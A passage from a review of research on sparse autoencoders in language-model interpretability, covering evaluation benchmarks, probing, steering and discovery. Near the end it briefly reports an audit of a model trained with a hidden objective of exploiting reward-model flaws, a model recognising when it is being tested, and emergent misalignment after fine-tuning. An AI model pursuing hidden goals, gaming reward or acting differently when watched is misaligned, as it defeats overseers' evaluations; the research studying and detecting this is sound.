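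The main comparison doesn't include plain top-k, but Korznikov and colleagues report in an appendix that its restricted versions also stayed competitive with full training, at an L0 of 160 on the same Gemma layer. They infer that top-k's advantage on artificial data was an artefact of that data. This doesn't follow from their own argument, because if the tests can't distinguish right directions from wrong ones, similar scores don't show that the trained top-k autoencoder learned the wrong ones.

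### Autoencoders trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made the language model random and trained the autoencoder in full. They used top-k autoencoders with k = 32 on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which extends the shuffled-weights control of Bricken's group to much larger models. Besides the trained models, they used three random kinds:

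- models with the weights they had before any training
- models with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- models with the same replacement everywhere except in the trained embeddings and unembeddings

They also ran trained models on meaningless input, with a new random vector for every occurrence of every token.

For each autoencoder, 100 latents were sampled and their labels scored by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while those for the meaningless input were close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained version had a clearer advantage. Measures of reconstruction were also often similar for trained and random models. The exception is loss recovered, which is not meaningful for a random model because its predictions are bad whether or not its hidden states are replaced.

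A random model can yield interpretable latents because it preserves patterns in its input. If a state is a sparse sum, x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wx = f₁(Wd₁) + f₂(Wd₂) + …

The features' directions change but their strengths do not, so the result is still a sparse sum of the same features. Heap and colleagues found latents in the random models for single words such as "papers", "trainers" and "tasks". Their small experiments also suggest that random MLPs can make their input sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more.

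To distinguish such latents from more abstract ones, they used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation is spread over tokens. A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of zero, while one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of three bits. The average entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, but in random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

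Token variety and label accuracy together separate the trained model from the random ones better than either measure does alone. In random models, the more varied the tokens on which a latent fired, the worse its label predicted its firing. The trained model also had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate labels, but an average over all latents hides them.

Interpretability scores can stay about the same when reconstruction gets worse. Heap and colleagues trained a very small autoencoder on Pythia-1B, with twice as many latents as dimensions and k = 4. It reconstructed hidden states much worse than their standard autoencoder, but its fuzzing scores were similar.

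They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models. They cite earlier work on chess, where autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. In chess, researchers can check latents against the position on the board, which makes the difference easier to detect.

### What the benchmarks measure

Karvonen and colleagues built *SAEBench* to assess autoencoders more broadly than by the usual trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. They trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs, including top-k, and scored them on eight tests. These include reconstruction, automated interpretability, probing, editing, feature absorption and unlearning, where the aim is to suppress a model's knowledge of biology while preserving the rest.

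The other two tests ablate latents and measure the effect on probes. In spurious correlation removal, a probe learns to detect a profession from examples in which profession and gender always go together. Ablating the latents most associated with gender should make the probe rely on profession alone. In targeted probe perturbation, ablating the latents for one profession should make the probe for that profession less accurate and leave the other probes unaffected.

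Good reconstruction did not reliably predict good results on other tests. With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction, followed by top-k. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed less well than either but did best on five of the eight tests in the usual range of L0. ReLU autoencoders had the worst loss recovered, but with more than 200 active latents they gave the best single-latent probes. No single L0 was best for every test, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise.

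Chanin, who worked on *SAEBench*, later checked whether six of its scores track quality. On artificial data with known features, a perfect autoencoder, with the true directions and strengths, scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on spurious correlation removal. When the test ablated 500 latents, better autoencoders tended to score worse. On Gemma 2 2B, targeted probe perturbation scores fell as training continued whenever the test ablated 50 or more latents. Chanin recommends abandoning both tests. Matryoshka's lead on them is therefore weak evidence of quality, but its advantages in absorption, probing and editing don't depend on them.

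Probing did better, because its scores generally rose with the match between learned and true directions. But the scores reached a ceiling early. A probe that could use 16 latents detected single features with over 99% accuracy in almost every autoencoder, even though the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Automated interpretability and editing need real text or a real model, so nobody can check them against known answers in this way.

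The scores are also noisy. Evaluating the same autoencoder repeatedly with different random seeds showed that a difference of less than about 0.035 between two single-latent probing scores is unreliable. Chanin then trained four similar Matryoshka variants with three seeds each. On many tests, including the *SAEBench* version of single-latent probing, a different variant scored best for each seed. The most reliable test was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

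None of this means that the tests are blind to training. Chanin also scored an autoencoder with entirely random weights, adjusted to have the same L0 as a trained one:

| Test | Trained | Random weights | Trained, decoder shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-latent probes | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Editing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Random weights lowered every score, so some of the success of Korznikov and colleagues' restricted autoencoders came from the parts that were trained. But without such a control, readers could easily mistake an accuracy of 0.74 for evidence that the latents are meaningful.

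Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and Heap and colleagues conclude much the same about theirs. This is fair for the experiments on language models, where high scores were possible even with random parts. The experiments on artificial data support a harsher conclusion, because the true directions were known and most of the autoencoders missed them. For new designs, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three restricted versions on the same data and reporting the gap on each test separately.

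## Features against simpler methods: detecting, steering and discovering

An autoencoder can score well on labels and reconstruction even when part of it is random. Some researchers therefore test autoencoders on tasks where they can measure success without examining latents, such as detecting a harmful request or changing what a model writes. These tasks also allow a comparison with simpler methods, which usually need some labelled examples or a well-written prompt, while an autoencoder needs millions or billions of hidden states.

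### Spotting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the best-known negative results in March 2025. They wanted to detect prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. They expected a probe limited to a few latents to do better on unfamiliar prompts because it would pick up the concept itself and ignore accidental patterns in the training data.

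They took harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, both public collections. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get a model to comply, to some harmful requests and put alarming text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words. The 4,046 training prompts used four jailbreaks and two such tasks. Another 3,850 prompts, from different collections and with two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks, tested the probes outside the training distribution.

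The team measured each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. A linear probe on the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe on the single best latent could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the dictionary further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

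The limit on the number of latents does not explain the whole gap. Apart from a constant, a linear probe's score is w·x, where w is its list of weights. The hidden state x is the reconstruction x̂ plus an error e, so

w·x = w·x̂ + w·e

and w·x̂ is, again apart from a constant, a weighted sum of all the active latents. A probe trained on the reconstruction can therefore use every latent but not the error. On familiar prompts, such a probe lost at most 0.0024 in AUROC. On unfamiliar prompts it lost 0.048 with the original dictionary and 0.039 with the one trained further on chat. A loss of 0.048 means that the probe ranks about one pair in 20 wrongly, instead of one in 1,000. The error apparently contains information that helps a probe recognise harmful intent in new forms.

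### A hundred and thirteen datasets

A test on a single concept could understate the method's usefulness if that concept suits it poorly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence implies another. They used JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments with top-k dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B.

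For each task, the researchers selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on them. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers on the hidden state, ranging from logistic regression to a small neural network. They imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. If latents are useful, adding them to the options should improve the practitioner's results on new test data.

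With plenty of clean, balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, because a good choice of basis matters less when there is enough data. They therefore tried four harder conditions:

- Scarce data, with as few as two training examples.
- Imbalanced classes, in which one class made up as little as 5% of the examples.
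- Wrong labels, for up to half of the training examples.
- A change in the kind of text between training and testing, on eight datasets.

In the first two conditions, latents gave the practitioner no meaningful average improvement at any setting. In the other two, validation data are misleading, so the researchers compared probes on latents directly with logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on average.

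These results differ from those of an earlier Anthropic study, which found a slight advantage for latents. In that study, the probe used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, the share on which latents beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baselines used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% with a baseline that used the whole text and learned which tokens to weight most. In a later post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the group says that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

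A latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent does not fire on the French phrase at all. Templeton's Golden Gate Bridge latent fired in every language the team tried, but readers could not learn of this difference from the labels alone.

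### What a weak probe leaves open

Poor detection would refute the interpretability claims only if good latents always made good probes, and they may not. A probe trained directly on hidden states can use whatever direction best fits the labelled examples. A probe on latents is at a disadvantage even if every latent has an accurate label, because it is limited to directions that the autoencoder learned without labels and to a reconstruction that has lost information.

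The target may also be a mixture of many latents. If harmful intent depended equally on 200 independent latents, the best 20 would account for only a tenth of its variation. Smith and colleagues consider this possible, since people who label data decide what counts as "harmful" according to their own values. The language model's concept may be slightly different, in which case a latent that represents it perfectly would still do worse on the benchmark.

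When the DeepMind results came out, Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, made the broader objection that even if an autoencoder split hidden states into understandable latents without losing anything, probes limited to a few of them might not generalise much better than ordinary probes. He argued that these experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, which isn't a claim about autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that even a model's true features might help a probe only slightly.

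Neel Nanda, who led the DeepMind team and was senior author of the 113-dataset study, replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable. Nanda took a large gap as a sign that the dictionary had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model or because the autoencoder was poor. Nanda also stressed that the team changed its view because of several failures together, including absorption and low sensitivity.

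The objection protects some claims better than others. Neither study changed latents and measured the effect on the output, so the evidence from clamping is unaffected. A latent can also fire reliably on one describable context and be useless for detecting harmful intent. But the results do weaken the claim that a dictionary covers everything in the hidden state, because the probe on reconstructions lost accuracy even though the reconstructions were built from all the latents. The "living room" latent is also a reason not to trust short labels, since its label names a concept while the latent responds to one language's words for it.

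### AxBench

Steering might suit latents better, because each latent has a direction that can be added to the hidden state. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a large comparison of ways to make a model bring a given concept into its answers. It covers two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The 500 concepts for each layer came from the published labels of that layer's latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it.

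The main alternative to the latents was a difference of averages. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 passages containing it, and the researchers paired these with 72 ordinary answers. They subtracted the average hidden state of the ordinary answers from that of the passages and added the resulting direction to the hidden state at a chosen strength. They also tried prompting, in which another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and several kinds of fine-tuning.

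A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but an answer with a zero on any of them, such as a fluent answer that ignores the concept, scores zero overall. For each concept and method, the researchers chose the steering strength on five instructions and tested it on another five.

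| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent that best fits the labelled passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
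| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Latents did worse than the difference of averages at both detection and steering, but at steering both methods were far behind prompting. The gap between the two methods is also less consistent across concepts than their average scores suggest. The difference of averages beat the latent on about 59% of concepts, counting ties as half, while prompting beat the latent on 94%.

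The detection results depend partly on the labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the latents' published labels and chose the latent that best separated the labelled passages, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Many dictionaries evidently contain a good detector with a different label. However, counting words did almost as well, so the concepts in the test passages can mostly be identified from vocabulary, and a high score is weak evidence that a latent can detect abstract concepts.

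A good detector can be poor at steering. The linear probe was nearly the best at detection but among the worst at steering, and choosing latents by how well they detect did not make them steer better. A detector can use any difference between two groups of hidden states, even one that has no effect on later layers, whereas steering requires a direction that does affect later layers.

An autoencoder's directions exist before anyone names a concept, whereas the alternatives need new examples for each concept. The table does not show this advantage, but it was small in this case because the training passages for a concept cost less than a cent, based on the cost per example that Wu and colleagues give.

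### Choosing a latent by its effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that AxBench had used the wrong latents. They distinguish latents that mostly respond to the input from those that mostly affect the output. To find the latter, they take the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction should promote most, amplify the latent while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience,", and check whether one of those tokens becomes likely. The resulting output score requires only one run of the model.

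One latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model fires strongly on the word "primary" but has an output score near zero. Amplifying it eventually made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 has a high output score for "hair" but does not fire on hair-related tokens. Steering with it made the model continue "She saw" with a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Few latents scored high on both input and output. Input latents were more common in early layers and output latents in late ones, and Liu and Deng found a similar pattern from the weights in Llama.

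On AxBench's concepts for Gemma 2 9B, Arad and colleagues kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Latents, as tested by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, as tested by Arad and colleagues, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
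| Latents with a high output score | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Filtering raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31 compared with the paper's rerun without a filter, so the paper's description of a two- to threefold improvement overstates the filter's effect. The unfiltered rerun already scored well above the original results, perhaps because it used different instructions or because the judge was inconsistent. The paper includes no rerun of the other methods, whose scores might have risen too.

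Removing a latent also removes its concept from the test, while the other methods had to steer towards all 500 concepts. Steering towards a removed concept would require another method. The filtered results show that latents with a measurable effect on the output can steer about as well as some trained methods, but not that a dictionary contains such a latent for any given concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, changed how latents are labelled. They ran Gemma 2 9B on Stack Exchange posts and matched latents to the tags that users had given the posts, such as "baseball". They kept at most the 50 best matches for each forum and chose a steering strength for each latent. On several forums, the latents scored about as well as the published LoRA result, but below prompting. Most of the improvement remained when they stopped selecting latents by their effect on the output,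 so better labels were enough to find latents that steer.

This is good evidence that some latents have accurate names and effects that match those names. It is weaker evidence for comparing methods, because the concepts were simpler than AxBench's and prompting also improved on them. The researchers also started from the tags that latents matched best, and they used labelled data, which gives up the autoencoder's main practical advantage. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering with latents controlled damage and consider it less useful in production than in research.

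Other work supports the view that selection matters. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that steering with the latents that correlate best with a behaviour is suboptimal. Latents whose directions resembled a probe's steered about equally well, so a concept split among several latents may need all of them. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* selects latents by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token, which improved steering scores by about 53% over selecting by Arad's output score.

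The same experiments qualify the finding, mentioned earlier, that interpretability is unrelated to steering. Across all 90 autoencoders, with no selection of latents, more interpretable dictionaries steered somewhat better (rank correlation 0.30). The correlation fell to about zero when the researchers counted only the latents that passed their selection rule. Labels therefore help somewhat in avoiding useless latents, but not in choosing among effective ones.

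### Removing one concept and leaving the rest

Steering adds a concept to an answer, but researchers may want to remove one without disturbing others. A finer decomposition should help with that. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared latents with the individual coordinates of the hidden state, which they call neurons. They used five datasets with labelled concepts, such as parts of speech and news topics.

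Their method reduces an activation according to how strongly it indicates the unwanted concept. For a given latent or coordinate, they estimate how often each activation value occurs with each concept. If p is the resulting probability that an activation of strength z comes from the unwanted concept, they replace z with

z′ = (1 − p)z

An activation of 5 drops to 0.5 if it indicates the concept with 90% probability, but only to 4.5 if the probability is 10%. The method reduces activations this way only within the range of values typical of the concept, where the probability estimates are reliable.

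Fereidouni and colleagues measured precision as the drop in the model's accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the others. Partial suppression was more precise on latents than on coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons, and another partial method was more precise on latents in all 40. When the relevant units were set to zero, latents were more precise in only 19 of 40, no better than chance. A latent may respond to several concepts at different strengths, and zeroing it removes that distinction.

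This supports the claim that latents separate concepts better than single coordinates do, but single coordinates are a weak baseline. The experiment doesn't include a difference of averages, which other evidence suggests could do well. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports a comparison on controlling which language Llama 3.1 8B writes in. A difference of averages in the hidden state scored 84.5, and one calculated from latents scored 42.3. The best settings for the two methods used different layers, so the survey doesn't attribute the whole gap to the dictionary.

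A successful edit also doesn't show how the model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a known counterexample. As an illustration, suppose u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, where u indicates a concept but has no effect on the output, and v affects the output but is normally zero. The hidden state is 0 without the concept and u with it. If a researcher copies only the component along (u + v)/√2 from the second state into the first, the result is ½u + ½v. The output changes because the edit adds a v component that neither original state had, so the edit works through a route the model doesn't normally use.

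### Finding what nobody was looking for

Autoencoders should have their clearest advantage in discovery, as when Bricken and colleagues found an unexpected latent for readable text encoded in base64. Latents also helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their own data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless collection turned out to contain questions. The team doubted they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. They corrected the data before running the comparison, so the latents contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score, even though the probe outperformed them.

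Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries and then tried to repeat them without latents. In a dataset for telling human writing from text written by a language model, a latent with an AUROC of 0.82 fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The machine-written texts ended more often with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. When the researchers ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

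Another latent's activations seemed to conflict with a standard dataset's labels for which sentences were grammatical. Many of the sentences where they differed were ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models contradicted 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. Logistic regression could also find wrongly labelled sentences, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on them, probably because it was not trained on the faulty labels. The researchers first found both problems through the latents, and ready-made descriptions of the latents made the search easier, but neither discovery required an autoencoder.

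Anthropic tested discovery on a larger scale in 2025. Its researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the systems that score its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, with methods that included autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data, so its failure does not show which of the two was essential. Marks, who worked on the audit, later wrote that searching the training data by meaning had proved a good baseline, and that training data was easier to understand without interpretability than the researchers had realised. Such searches require access to the training data.

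In the same year, OpenAI used latents to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to do one narrow thing wrong, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. The researchers compared how strongly latents fired before and after the fine-tuning. One latent that had become more active normally fires on quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it improved the fine-tuned models' behaviour. Other researchers found a direction with a comparable effect in a smaller model by subtracting one average hidden state from another, so controlling the behaviour did not require a dictionary. But the latent also helps explain the behaviour, because the texts on which it fires suggest that the model had adopted a kind of character.

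Sparse autoencoders compare most favourably with other methods in hypothesis generation, where the aim is to explain a collection of texts. HypotheSAEs trains an autoencoder on text embeddings and selects latents that predict an outcome, such as which of two headlines attracts more readers. A language model then describes each latent, and the description becomes a hypothesis to test on new data. In the paper that introduced it, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as its competitors on real datasets. For this purpose, the latents only need to describe the texts well, whether or not a language model uses them in its computation.

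Marks sees a further use in cases where researchers know what they want to remove but have no data that isolate it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* describes work on a classifier that confused profession with gender, as in the *SAEBench* test of spurious correlations. People read the labels of the latents the classifier relied on and removed those related to gender, without any examples that separated gender from profession. Later work found that deleting gendered words from the texts also did well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed but thinks the argument still holds for subtler cases, such as telling a model's own view from its guess about what a person wants to hear. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would be common, since developers could put the same effort into creating the missing data.

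### Practice at developers

After their 2025 results, Smith and colleagues deprioritised fundamental research on autoencoders. They kept the method for exploratory work, such as debugging unexpected behaviour, and recommended that others spend less effort on improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. They also noted that linear probes might already be good enough for monitoring harmful requests with little compute. In the exchange with Marks, Rajamanoharan compared autoencoders to clustering algorithms, which can reveal structure in data without finding its true categories. Marks largely agreed and had never expected autoencoders to do more than that.

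Nanda later described the team's new approach in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now starts from a safety problem in current models and measures progress on a task that can be tested. Nanda's first example was Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Good behaviour during a test is less reassuring if the model knows it is a test. Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal directions connected with this recognition and checked whether the model then behaved worse. Such an experiment needs directions with a known effect but does not depend on a complete dictionary.

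In October 2026, Lamsiyah and colleagues gave similar advice for research on language processing. They recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known. To control a model's output, they suggest trying directions in the hidden state before training a dictionary. They consider an autoencoder more compelling when researchers want to explore, or to ask many different questions with one set of latents. They note that most published comparisons change several things at once, including the dictionary, the rule for selecting latents and the way of intervening. They propose testing every combination with the same labelled data and tuning effort to find out which change causes a difference.
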